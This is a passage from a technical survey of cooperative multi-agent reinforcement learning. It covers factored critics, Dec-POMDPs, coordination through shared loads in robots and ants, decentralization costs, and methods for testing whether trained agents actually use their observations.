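Flavin and Sen made the broadest comparison. They combined six ways of handling a many-part action with three families of learning algorithm and three kinds of action (discrete, continuous and mixed). The six ways were separate networks, separate outputs on a shared network, sums, monotonic mixtures, joint scoring and sequential choice. Dropping invalid combinations left 220 configurations across four tasks. They ran each one five times, for 1,100 runs in total.

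Their most dramatic result concerns training and comes from an experiment separate from the main comparison. It used the Contextual-Decoupler, where the state names the active agent and its target. The learner was PPO, which raises the probability of actions that turn out better than a critic expected. An ordinary PPO critic gives both agents the same signal. Under random play with five actions, the active agent's hits and misses give the reward a standard deviation of 0.8, and the idle agent has to detect its own 0.1 penalty within that noise. A factored critic learns a separate contribution for each agent.

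| PPO critic | Final reward (16 runs) | Steps to reach a reward of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One value for the state | 6.7 | not within 100,000 |
| Sum of the agents' contributions | 82.3 | 61,376 |
| Sum, with credit weighted by influence | 85.3 to 85.9 | 56,932 to 59,861 |
| Monotonic mixture | 85.3 | 55,821 |
| Monotonic mixture, with weighted credit | 87.4 to 89.2 | 50,165 to 51,478 |

In every row, the two agents chose their actions separately and saw only the state. The increase from 6.7 to between 82 and 89 therefore comes entirely from better credit assignment during training, and the task provides no evidence that agents need to see each other's actions.

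Flavin and Sen designed Hybrid-Shoot and CoopPush to isolate the need for agents to know each other's actions, and each has a dependent and an independent version. In Hybrid-Shoot's independent mode, a shot can hit any target, and a single number sets its position, so no part of the action has to match another. The published learning curves cover both modes of Hybrid-Shoot but only the dependent layout of CoopPush, so they don't show how much each method's performance drops as dependence grows.

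The Hybrid-Shoot curves also reflect a problem that has little to do with whether the parts of the action depend on each other. The discrete versions of SAC, the actor-critic method, performed poorly because SAC rewards randomness, while the number of good actions in this task shrinks with every hit.

Sequential choice scored highest overall in the main comparison, but the time and parameters it needs grow with the number of action parts. It was the best version of SAC, and among Q-learning methods it shared first place with separate networks. With PPO, factored critics beat it, and Flavin and Sen suspect that feeding one random choice into the next added more noise than useful information. They recommend additive methods as the default and sequential choice when the extra computation is feasible.

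The ranking doesn't show whether the gain came from seeing earlier actions or from having more parameters. Sequential policies use a full network for each part of the action. Separate networks do too, and in Q-learning they did equally well without seeing any other action. Flavin and Sen credit part of both results to the number of parameters. Testing a sequential policy of the same size with its action inputs blanked out would separate the two explanations.

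## What happens when each agent sees only part of the state?

When every agent sees the whole state, each can in principle work out what its partners will do. Warehouse robots with short-range sensors can't, because each robot's teammates make choices that depend on things it hasn't seen.

### A model of partial views

Researchers describe such teams with a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Like the fully observed model, it has states, joint actions, transition probabilities and one shared reward, but it adds an observation for each agent. When joint action *a* leads to state *s′*, the agents receive the observations *o* = (*o₁*, …, *oₙ*) with probability *O*(*o* | *a*, *s′*). Each agent sees only its own observation and generally doesn't see the reward while acting.

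A single observation may say too little. An agent that sees only its position, for instance, needs two readings to work out its velocity. Each agent therefore acts on its *history hᵢ*, the list of its own past actions and observations:

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

When each agent sees only part of the state, the joint policy is still factored, but each factor has a different input. Amato notes that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies using the history.

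### Why partial views make planning so much harder

With a full view, a planner can find the best joint action for each state in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

Planning is harder for a single controller when it sees only part of the state, but it can still plan for each history separately. It keeps a *belief*, the probability of each state given its history. Its best action after one history doesn't depend on what it would have done after another, so it can plan backwards from the last step.

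Two agents can't plan this way. Agent A's best action depends on what B will do, which depends on B's history, so A must consider what B would do after every history B might have. B's best choices depend on what A would do after every history that B thinks possible, including some that A knows didn't happen. The planner therefore has to choose both complete policies together. The lamp with the unreliable camera was a one-step case, in which A's choice depended on whether B had seen the light.

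Suppose each of two agents has two actions and receives one of two observations per step. Over four steps, an agent can face 15 different histories, so it has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies, and the pair has about a billion. With a fifth step, the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Amato uses counts like these to convey the difficulty, but they can't fully explain it, because a central controller that saw both observations would have even more policies to choose from. The controller's problem is still easier because it can settle its choices one history at a time.

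Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that solving a Dec-POMDP over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It is provably larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time method can solve every Dec-POMDP. This is a worst-case result, and particular teams may have much easier problems.

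### Two thrusters that each see one velocity

Hiding part of the state sometimes matters little. If the thrusters have to bring the mass to a target and each agent sees the position and velocity on its own axis, performance drops only slightly, because each agent mostly needs to move its own coordinate to the target quickly and stop.

The loss is larger if the team has to match the two velocities. Suppose each velocity starts at −4, 0 or +4 with equal chance, independently of the other. A thrust changes a velocity by at most 1 per step, and after every step the team is penalized by the square of the difference between the velocities.

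If the mass starts at (0, +4) and both agents see both velocities, each pushes its velocity towards the other's. The difference falls from 4 to 2 to 0, and the team's total penalty is 4. If each agent sees only its own velocity, the x-agent can't tell whether its partner is moving at +4, moving at −4 or at rest. Remembering earlier steps doesn't help, because its own velocity carries no information about the other axis. Its best option is to stay at 0 while the y-agent brakes. The difference falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the total penalty is 14.

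Braking to zero is a convention that works without information about the partner. It is the best plan here because it brings all the possible velocities together as fast as the thrusters allow. The team's average penalty over the nine starting pairs is 18.7, compared with 14.2 under full view. No training method can remove this difference, because it comes from the missing observation.

### Using what everyone knows

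In most real teams, agents share some information and keep some private. The *common-information approach*, which Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013, turns the team's problem into one for a single imaginary coordinator.

The coordinator sees only what all the agents know. Since the agents' actions should also depend on their private information, it gives each agent a *prescription* instead of an action. A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to every possible private observation, and each agent applies its rule to what it has seen. The coordinator needn't exist, because every agent has the common information and can do the same calculation, as long as they agree on how to break ties.

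In the velocity-matching task, the agents' common information at the start is only the possible velocities and their probabilities. The best prescription for each agent is to push −1 if its velocity is +4, rest if it is 0 and push +1 if it is −4. If each agent also learns its partner's velocity one step late, then after the first push both know the starting velocities and the rule they both followed, so they can work out the present velocities exactly. Velocities of (0, +4) become (0, +3), then (+1, +2), and then one agent, chosen by convention, matches the other's velocity.

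| What each agent sees | Cost from (0, +4) | Average cost over all starts |
|---|---|---|
| Both velocities | 4 | 14.2 |
| Own velocity now, partner's one step late | 10 | 16.9 |
| Own velocity only | 14 | 18.7 |

The coordinator faces an ordinary single-controller problem with partial information, except that it chooses rules instead of actions. With three private velocities and three thrusts, each agent has 27 possible rules for choosing a thrust based on its velocity, and the pair has 729. With nine private velocities, the pair has about 387 million. If all information is common, a rule is an action and the problem is fully observed. If none is, the coordinator must choose complete policies in advance, so the approach saves no computation. It is most useful when agents have little private information or soon share it.

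### A shared load as a channel

Robots carrying one object share its motion, even if they exchange no messages. Wang and Schwager (2015), in *Multi-Robot Manipulation with no Communication Using Only Local Measurements*, used this to make robots agree on a force. If an object of mass *M* has velocity *v* and acceleration *a*, and friction is proportional to velocity with coefficient *μ*, Newton's second law gives the sum of the robots' forces:

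$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j = Ma+\mu v$$

Each robot can calculate the right-hand side from its own measurements. It then changes its force at the rate

$$\dot F_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j-N F_i$$

Suppose four robots push in the same direction with forces of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The sum is 4, so the first robot lowers its force and the others raise theirs until each pushes with a force of 1, while the total stays the same throughout. No robot learns how hard any particular partner is pushing, but the sum is enough because the goal is for all four to push equally.

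If one robot leads by holding its force at 2, the same rule makes each follower's force approach 2, so the total force on the load approaches 8. Wang and Schwager (2016), in *Force-Amplifying N-robot Transport System (Force-ANTS) for cooperative planar manipulation without communication*, developed this method to let a robot or a person steer a heavy object with a small force. The leader knows the route, and the followers need no navigation information.

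Rotation complicates the method, because robots at different points on a turning object measure different velocities. The 2015 proof requires that robots attach in pairs on opposite sides of the centre of mass, and that

$$\frac{M}{J}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert r_i\rVert^2<N$$

where *J* is the object's moment of inertia and *rᵢ* is robot *i*'s position relative to the centre. For a uniform disc, this holds if all the robots are within about 71 percent of the radius, and it fails if they are all at the rim. Each robot must also know the object's mass, the friction coefficient and the number of robots, and the analysis leaves out static friction. Under these conditions, 1,001 simulated robots moved a grand piano. Stanford's *Multi-Robot Manipulation without Communication* reports a physical test of the approach with four wheeled robots.

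Later systems relax some of these requirements. *A force-mediated controller for cooperative object manipulation* (Carey and Werfel, 2022) studies robots that help a leader without information about the task, the surroundings or the rest of the team. Conflicts are unavoidable under these restrictions, but the robots try to reduce them using the forces they sense through the object. In *Distributed Cascade Force Control of Soft-Tactile-Based Multi-robot System for Object Transportation*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) had robots with soft touch sensors push an object of unknown mass towards a moving target, in simulation and on hardware.

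Other teams learn to coordinate through the load they carry. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each drone observes its own state and identity, the load's position and orientation, and the target. All the drones have the load and target information, but each drone's own state is private. After centralised training, the drones controlled a real load's position and orientation without exchanging messages. *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (2025) reports that teams of two to four legged robots pinched, lifted and moved boxes without communication or a rigid connection. The boxes weighed only 1 to 2 kilograms, and weak arms, calibration errors and soft boxes left a large gap between simulation and hardware.

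### How ants steer a load

Ants use a similar channel. In *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals*, Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2015) filmed longhorn crazy ants carrying ring-shaped food towards their nest and tracked the load and the ants around it over more than 70 metres of movement.

Ants walking freely know the way to the nest, but carriers soon lose track of it, probably because the load obstructs their antennae. A newly attached ant improves the load's direction by about half a bit of information and steers for 5 to 20 seconds. On average, between 0.35 and 1.4 ants were steering at any time, so the group depended on a steady supply of newcomers. When the researchers moved the load and its carriers to a clean board with no free ants, the load wandered.

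The model assumes that ants carrying a load interact only through forces on it. Informed ants pull towards the nest. The others tend to pull if they are at the front and lift if they are at the back, but they sometimes switch at random. If they switch too often, they don't pull together, and if they switch too rarely, they ignore a newcomer. The model fits the observed movements well, which supports the idea that the ants need no other signal, though it doesn't rule one out.

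Larger teams of ants move more steadily but are harder to steer. Loads with a 1-centimetre radius could get past a U-shaped barrier that required moving back 5 centimetres, but loads with a 4-centimetre radius, which more than 100 ants can carry, could not.

Chatterjee, Tzook and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, tested this by having a robot play the newcomer. They hinged the load so that it swung in a circle, and the robot pushed against its motion with forces of 0.1 to 1 millinewton (a single ant pulls with about 0.1). They ran 577 trials across four group sizes and compared the effects of pushes of about 0.3 millinewtons five seconds after each push ended. The effect was largest for groups of 15 to 20 ants. Groups of 2 to 4 responded but soon changed direction again, and groups of 50 to 60 mostly kept moving in their original direction.

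Through a shared load, agents can sense only the combined effect of all the forces, so one informed agent can be hard to notice in a large group. In theory, the robot followers avoid this problem because they keep adjusting until they match the leader, whereas ants tend to reinforce the load's current motion. In the models in *Consensus or Deadlock?* (McCreery, Correll and colleagues, 2016), groups broke deadlocks only if individuals gave up more readily when they were pulling against the majority.

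### One body, several agents

The motors of a single robot are also physically connected, so researchers use robot bodies to test teams with partial views. Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which Peng, Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2021, divides the joints of simulated robots among agents. One version of the two-legged cheetah has six agents, one per joint. A setting *k* determines how many joints away each agent can see. At *k* = 0 an agent sees only its own joint, and at *k* = 1 it also sees the adjacent ones. The six joints form a chain, so an agent at the foot sees all of them only at *k* = 5.

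MaBrax, part of the JaxMARL software that Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues released in 2023, provides similar tasks on a faster simulator. Each agent sees its own joints, the adjacent joints, and the position and velocity of the robot's main body. Every agent therefore sees the body's velocity, the signal that Seyde and colleagues emphasised, but not the joints far from its own. It may still infer something about those hidden joints, because torques applied there also move its own joints.

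Widening each agent's view can't lower the best achievable score, because agents can ignore what they don't need, but it can make learning harder, just as seeing more of the other agents' actions can. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Wu and Wu, 2025) cites an earlier experiment at a simulated traffic junction, where QMIX agents did better with a limited view than with a very narrow or complete one. The paper's own method picks a viewing distance at the start of each training episode, favouring distances that recently earned high returns but also trying neglected ones. On a 10-by-10 grid, the options ranged from 2 cells to 10, which covers the whole map. The method improved results in foraging, warehouse and StarCraft tasks, which suggests that the widest view was not always the easiest to learn from.

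### The price of decentralization

A team may score below a central controller because its agents lack information or because they failed to learn compatible choices. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these causes by simulating a system of four deteriorating components. Each component has its own agent, which can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The system works as long as at least *k* components work, and the team pays for repairs, inspections and the risk of failure.

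The system is small enough for a conventional solver to find a nearly optimal central plan, with cost *C\**. The *price of decentralization* is the percentage by which a team's cost exceeds it:

$$\Delta_{\text{dec}}=\frac{C_{\text{dec}}-C^{*}}{C^{*}}\times 100\%$$

Bhustali and colleagues trained nine learning methods 10 times each. The inputs are beliefs, which are the probabilities that a component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. Some methods use the beliefs for all four components, while others give each agent only the beliefs for its own component. The table gives the excess cost of each method's best run.

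| Components that must work | Joint choice, all beliefs (DDQN) | Separate choice, all beliefs (DCMAC) | Separate choice, own belief (six methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.3% | −0.1% to 1.2% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% to 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 6.8% | 6.3% to 15.4% |

The negative value is within sampling error. When one working component is enough, having agents choose separately instead of jointly adds about 6 percentage points, even though every agent still sees everything. Limiting each agent's view to its own component adds about 4 more on average, but nothing for the best method, an actor-critic with a central critic. That method is also the most similar to DCMAC, so missing information probably explains little of the gap between the teams and the central plan.

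The 6-point loss comes from learning and isn't an unavoidable result of agents choosing separately. By the argument for an optimal factored policy, agents that all see the same beliefs could each play their part of the central plan. DCMAC's best run maintained only the second component, while the near-optimal plan maintained the first two. DCMAC also settled on the payoff of 7 in the climbing game, where there is nothing to observe, while the joint learners reached 11.

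Spare components make learning harder because the agents have to agree on who does the work. Suppose two components have failed, one working component is enough, a repair costs 10 and a system failure costs 100. When an agent's partner acts at random, the team pays 15 on average if the agent repairs and 55 if it does nothing. Both agents therefore learn to repair, and the team pays 20 instead of 10. Learning to repair does no harm when the system needs both components, because both repairs are then necessary.

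Under the best method with local views, the first two agents coordinated without observing anything about each other. Each repaired its component every five steps, one starting at step 4 and the other at step 7, so their repairs never coincided. Neither agent observed the time step. Each timed its repairs using the belief about its own component, which changes predictably between repairs and had the same starting point in every run. The other two agents let their components fail.

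Bhustali and colleagues computed only the central optimum, so it is unknown how much of the remaining 6.3 percent is unavoidable with local views. Finding out would require solving a Dec-POMDP for the best possible policy when each agent sees only its own components.

### More information when acting

Some teams can communicate part of the time. In *Centralized training with hybrid execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues studied agents that share observations over an unreliable link and don't know in advance how often it will work. Their method, MARO, trains agents on everyone's observations. It also trains a network to predict how the observations will change, and uses the predictions to fill in any observations that don't arrive.

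One task used to test MARO resembles the two thrusters. Two agents must cover two landmarks without colliding, but one sees both agents' positions and velocities only along the x-axis, and the other only along the y-axis. With QMIX and a communication link of random quality, agents that used only their own observations scored −177.8, and agents with MARO scored −145.7. The link always works at the first step, so the prediction network starts with both agents' observations. Across 24 combinations of task and learning algorithm, MARO matched or beat the alternatives in 22.

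Sharing observations only helps if the hidden information matters. Santos and colleagues left out several standard tasks in which agents gained nothing from sharing, even with perfect communication.

In *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) let agents communicate only during training. Each agent combines advice from the others, weighted by how useful it seems. Late in training, a penalty pushes the weight on other agents' advice towards zero, until each agent can act alone. The method outperformed earlier ones in StarCraft II and a football simulator. The trained agents still see only their own observations, so the method can help them find a better policy but can't supply information they lack when acting.

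### When a richer view in training misleads

Agents can learn to depend on information that later disappears. In the two-axis task, Santos and colleagues trained QMIX agents on all observations, then replaced missing observations with zeros during execution. These agents scored −201.2, worse than agents that had never seen their partner's observations. MARO had a milder form of the problem in a foraging task, scoring 0.44 against 0.55 for agents using only their own observations. When the researchers also hid some observations during training, MARO's score rose to 0.60.

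Copying a better-informed teacher can also go wrong. In the velocity-matching task, suppose the x-agent is at rest and the y-agent is moving at +4 or −4. A teacher that sees both velocities pushes the x-agent towards its partner's velocity, by +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A student that sees only its own velocity can't tell these cases apart, so if it copies the teacher's frequencies, it pushes in a random direction. After one step, the squared difference between the velocities is 4 if it guessed right and 16 if wrong, an average of 10. Staying at rest would give 9, but the teacher never does that when its partner is moving.

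A critic that sees the true state can undervalue actions that only gather information. In the maintenance problem, inspecting a component costs money and doesn't change its condition. If a critic sees the true damage and rates an action by its immediate cost plus the value of the next true state, inspection always looks worse than doing nothing. But an agent that can't see the damage may need to inspect the component to decide on a repair. Bhustali and colleagues gave their critics beliefs about the damage instead of the true damage, so the critics could take into account what an inspection had revealed.

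## How can we tell whether agents use the shared observation?

Agents can get a high team score without responding to what they see. For example, two agents that always push +1 earn the full reward in the penalty game. Agents that train together easily fall into such habits because each one learns what the others usually do. Training agents that see nothing is one way to find out whether a task allows this.

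### Agents without observations

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents on StarCraft combat maps, giving them only the time step and the identity of the unit each controlled. If a battle always starts the same way and involves no chance, such an *open-loop* policy can be optimal, because the team only has to replay the right sequence of actions. The open-loop agents did as well as agents with normal observations on several maps, and failed to learn a good policy on only four.

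The same group trained a network to reproduce QMIX's joint Q-values from the time step alone. For most of an episode, its error was 5 to 10 percent of the average Q-value. This is weaker evidence than the open-loop runs, because a network with a 5 percent error could miss every difference that determines which action is best. In the point-mass example, the best pair of thrusts was worth only one percent more than doing nothing. The group's replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes the units and their starting positions, and open-loop agents don't learn to win there.

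*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* describes blind agents that didn't receive even the time step. In its Prediction Game, each of four agents picks one of four actions and predicts the other three agents' picks. Sighted agents see their two neighbours' previous actions, and the reward measures prediction accuracy. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed ones. Each fixed agent repeats an action for a set number of steps before moving on to the next, so a partner that uses its observations could learn to predict it.

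| Agents | Score as trained | Score with two agents replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sighted, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, no memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did well because all four had settled into predictable action patterns. The scores after the replacement are about what guessing would produce. If the score is proportional to the share of correct predictions, two learners that predict each other perfectly and guess the actions of the two fixed agents would be right half the time and score about 5.

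An agent could watch its usual partners closely and still misread strangers, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the sighted agents ignored their observations. But the mutual information between their observations and actions was also low. The researchers then trained new agents alongside the fixed partners, which started each episode at a random point in their cycles. Agents with memory learned to predict the partners, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The mutual information was much higher this time, so the same kind of network does use its observations when a habit can't solve the task.

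Blind agents also earned non-trivial returns on several robots in MaBrax, where each agent controls some of a simulated body's joints. A blind network without memory has a constant input, so it can only draw its torques from one fixed distribution. Some of these returns may come from rewards for staying upright. Without a blind run for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a score on such a task reflects coordination.

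### Measuring dependence in trained agents

A blind run shows what a task requires, but not what a particular trained team does. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* examines trained teams directly, in 37 scenarios. The study trained agents with two versions of PPO, IPPO (a separate critic for each agent) and MAPPO (a central critic), each with and without memory. It recorded the agents' behaviour and estimated how much one quantity reveals about another.

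The most direct measure is the mutual information between an agent's observation and its action, divided by the uncertainty (entropy) of the action. In two small tasks, adding noise to trained agents' observations reduced reward more for the team with the higher value.

These estimates can be far off, however. The 2025 study estimated that observations in the card game Hanabi carry 69 percent of the maximum possible information about actions, while the 2026 study estimated 10 to 14 percent of the actions' actual entropy. The actual entropy can't exceed the maximum, so the 2026 percentage should be larger if the policies behaved alike. Either the policies or the estimators must have differed greatly.

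When agents have no memory and choose from a list of possible actions, researchers can avoid most of this problem by using the policy itself. They can feed it the recorded observations and subtract the average entropy of its action probabilities from the entropy of its average action probabilities.

Two other measures concern coordination. *Action–action coupling* is the dependence between two agents' simultaneous actions that remains once both current observations are known:

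$$\mathrm{AA}=I(A^i_t;\,A^j_t \mid O^i_t,\,O^j_t)$$

*Directed action information* is the extent to which one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past reveals:

$$\mathrm{DAI}_{i\to j}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau^i_{t-1};\,A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1})$$

Here *τ* is an agent's record of its own observations and actions up to the previous step, and *T* is the length of the episode. The researchers divide each measure by the remaining uncertainty about agent *j*'s action. They count a scenario as positive if the result exceeds a baseline from shuffled data. SMAX, in the table below, imitates the StarCraft maps but runs faster, and it has scenarios in the style of both the old benchmark and SMACv2.

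| Benchmark | Memory improves the score | Same-moment coupling | Influence of the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SMAX, old style | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2 style | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All scenarios | 16 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

The same-moment measure has a serious problem, so the MaBrax row is weaker evidence than it first appears for the idea that robot bodies coordinate more through the results of past actions than by matching simultaneous ones.

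### What can positive coupling mean?

If two agents have no memory and choose separately, their joint policy is factored, so the coupling is exactly zero, however well they coordinate. Yet the study reports values of 0.01 to 0.02 for memoryless agents in all five layouts of the original Overcooked, a cooking game in which both agents see everything. These values are estimation error. Agents with memory have values of about 0.01 in the same layouts, so the data contain no clear sign of coupling there, although the study counts all five layouts as positive.

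Agents with memory can have real coupling. Suppose the corridor robots toss coins until they first pass each other and then repeat whatever worked. Later, both see the same corridor and swerve the same way because both remember the first success. Across many such pairs or episodes, their actions share one bit of information even after accounting for the current view. The coupling disappears if the measure also includes what each robot remembers. Agents with memory had a measured coupling of 0.06 in one task with a communication channel, possibly for this reason. For agents that draw their random numbers separately, positive coupling always means that the measure leaves out something the agents know.

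Estimation can also create apparent coupling. Recorded observations rarely repeat exactly, so the estimator compares moments with similar observations, and the remaining differences can affect both agents. For example, the two thrusters each copy a two-valued state correctly nine times in ten. If the estimator assigns the wrong state to 2 percent of the moments, the estimated coupling is about 0.009 bits, or 1.8 percent of the remaining uncertainty about an action. That is as large as the Overcooked readings.

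The shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this. Shuffling each agent's actions within an episode breaks the link between the two agents, but it also breaks the link between each agent and its observations. The baseline therefore shows what the estimator finds when actions are unrelated to the state, while the question is about agents that both respond to the state. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (Runge, 2017) reports simulations in which a full shuffle gave baseline values that were too low, so the test found dependence too often where none existed.

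Runge's remedy is to exchange values only between moments when the conditioning variables, here the observations, are similar. With 1,000 samples, exchanging values among the 5 to 10 nearest neighbours gave well-calibrated tests. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) sets out when this method is valid, and proves that no valid test can detect much if the conditioning variables almost never repeat. This limit may well matter for a robot with many joints, which almost never returns to exactly the same state.

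The rule for counting positives adds to the problem, because a scenario counts as positive if just one of the four combinations of algorithm and memory exceeds the baseline's average. If the estimates scattered evenly and independently around that average, the rule would flag a scenario with four combinations 94 percent of the time, and about 34 of the 37 scenarios in total. The actual count was only 24, so many estimates must have fallen systematically below the baseline, but the rule offers little protection against false positives.

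The measure also misses the simplest conventions. If A always goes left and B always goes right, neither action is uncertain, so their mutual information is zero. The normalisation can also fail in MaBrax, because torques are continuous and the entropy of a continuous variable can be zero or negative, which leaves several entries undefined.

Directed action information suits shared-state coordination better. If the x-agent's push changes the velocity and the y-agent responds to the new velocity, the x-agent's past actions help predict the y-agent's next action, so the measure is positive. In a task where one agent can only send messages and the other has to act on them, the measure was high, as expected. But it would also be positive if the x-agent noticed a gust of wind one step before the y-agent did. The study's decision rule treats a positive value as causal influence, although the study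 also cautions in its discussion that the measures capture only statistical dependence. Establishing causal influence requires an intervention, in which an experimenter changes part of the system.

### Falsifying the shared observation

The velocity experiment with the penalty game is a good test case because a few simple policies could explain its results. Suppose the mass is moving at (+3, +3) and the experimenter shows one or both trained agents a false velocity for one step. The table gives the team's reward on that step, where *k* is the penalty for opposite thrusts.

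| What the agents see | Both always push +1 | Each follows its own velocity | Both follow the sum of the velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see (0, 0) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Both see (−3, −3) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the x-agent sees (−3, −3) | 10 | *k* | *k* |
| Only the x-agent sees (+3, −5) | 10 | 10 | *k* |

If an experimenter falsifies the observation for both agents at once, the score may not change even if the agents depend on the observation, because they still agree. In the second row, the agents that follow velocity reverse their thrusts together, and their score stays the same. The experimenter therefore has to record the actions as well as the score, and falsify the observation for one agent at a time. Showing only the x-agent a velocity of (+3, −5) distinguishes agents that use each other's velocity from agents that use only their own, but showing it (−3, −3) does not.

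False values should also be plausible. A trained team may almost never reach (+3, −5), and a network's response to an input it has never received reveals little about its normal behaviour. Replacing a value with zero has the same weakness. The QMIX agents with missing observations showed that a team given zeros may do worse than one that never had the information. Values from other recorded episodes avoid the most unnatural inputs, although combining parts of two real observations can still produce an impossible one.

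Retraining without velocity, as in the blind runs, tests whether a team needs it. Even if that team learns equally well, another team trained with velocity may still have come to rely on it. Giving the second team false velocity observations tests whether it does.

A third option is to delay one agent's observation, so that it sees the real velocity from one step earlier. Suppose both agents follow the sum of the velocities, and a stray first push leaves the mass with velocity (−1, 0). The delayed x-agent still sees a mass at rest and pushes +1 under the tie-break, while the y-agent pushes −1. The team receives one penalty, after which both push −1. A short delay does little harm in this game because the velocity soon stops changing sign. A delay should matter more in a walking robot, whose legs keep reversing direction. Measuring the drop in performance at different delays would show how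 quickly the motors have to respond to one another.

For DecQN, an experimenter can run the trained network twice at each step, once with the true state and once with an altered one, and take one motor's command from the second run. This requires no retraining, and the other motors' commands are still based on the true state.

### Pairing agents from different runs

Researchers who study cooperation with unfamiliar partners train several teams separately and then mix their members. They call a team's score with its own members *self-play* and the score of mixed teams *cross-play*. *ConventionPlay* (2026) records the results in a matrix

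$$X_{ij}=J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

in which *J* is the return when an agent from run *i* plays with one from run *j*. Policies that score well together follow compatible conventions.

Suppose four runs of the penalty game produce two teams that always push +1 and two that always push −1. Every team earns 10 per step in self-play. When an agent is paired with partners from the other three runs, it matches one and clashes with two, so at a penalty of −30 it averages (10 − 30 − 30)/3, or about −16.7 per step.

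The ideal test would use agents from independently written programs, since two runs of the same code may share accidental features. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compares that test with the usual shortcut of changing only the random seed and finds no meaningful difference, so changing only the seed seems adequate.

Cross-play detects arbitrary habits, but it doesn't directly show whether agents use the observation. If all four runs had happened to settle on +1, cross-play would be perfect even though every agent ignored the observation. Agents that use the observation correctly can also score badly. Suppose two agents both follow the sum of the velocities but break ties in opposite directions. Starting from rest, they push (+1, −1), the sum stays at zero, and they clash on every later step. A mixed team's score is therefore most informative alongside the false-observation tests.

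A training method called Other-Play could make the penalty game a better test. It removes conventions that depend on symmetries, according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026). In effect, each agent has to do well with a partner for whom equivalent options may have swapped labels. Reversing every sign leaves the penalty game unchanged, so "always +1" would fail with a partner whose signs are reversed. Two agents that follow the sum of the velocities would still match whenever the sum isn't zero. Unlike ordinary training, Other-Play would therefore give agents a reason to use the velocity.

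The same mixing could be done within one body by training DecQN twice on a walking robot, then controlling the left leg with one network and the right leg with the other while giving both the same state. If the robot still walked, the legs would be responding to the body in ways that don't depend on one particular training run. If it fell, the two runs might simply have learned different gaits.

### When agents expect different rewards

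Running every possible test case is expensive, so a cheap signal of trouble would help. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose one for agents that each learn their own Q-values from a shared reward. Since the agents will receive the same reward, their estimates of the best achievable return should roughly agree. The *Q-value gap* adds up the disagreements over all pairs of agents:

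$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\left|\max_{a}Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_{a}Q_j(o_j,a)\right|$$

Their method, DisQ, computes this gap for possible starting states and runs an episode only if the gap exceeds the 90th percentile of the gaps in 25 calibration episodes. Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its return is in the worst 5 percent of the same team's returns from random starts.

In one task, a speaker directs a listener to a landmark. When the two agents had learned separately, 11.4 percent of the randomly drawn starts that DisQ selected led to failure. Starts found by a genetic algorithm that searched for bad positions led to failure 10.8 percent of the time without DisQ and 22.7 percent with it. In a two-agent task, the average return fell steadily as the researchers raised the threshold on the gap.

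The method didn't always help. With three agents sharing one network in Simple Spread, where agents have to cover separate landmarks, only 3.4 percent of the starts it selected led to failure, a lower rate than with random choice. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, the method made no difference, and in 63 to 85 percent of the failures the gap never exceeded the threshold. The gap can also be misleading when agents are poorly trained, because their Q-values are still far from the true returns.

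DisQ uses only the first state, but problems may start later. For two separately trained agents in Simple Spread, 22 percent of failures had a large gap at the start, 59 percent developed one later and 18 percent never had one. Measuring the gap throughout an episode could therefore catch more failures, though 38 percent of the successful episodes also had a large gap at some point. With a shared network, a large gap during the episode was about as common in successes as in failures.

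A low return can come from one agent's mistake as well as from poor coordination. Gross and colleagues checked this by counting collisions. Among the separately trained pairs, agents collided in 47.6 percent of failures and 21.7 percent of other episodes, so failure is related to poor coordination but isn't a measure of it alone.

The gap makes sense for robot motors that each learn the full value separately. If they see the same state, a disagreement between them can only come from their training, whereas agents with partial views may disagree because one has seen a danger the others haven't. The gap can't be applied to DecQN, because its motors' separate utilities aren't estimates of the expected return.

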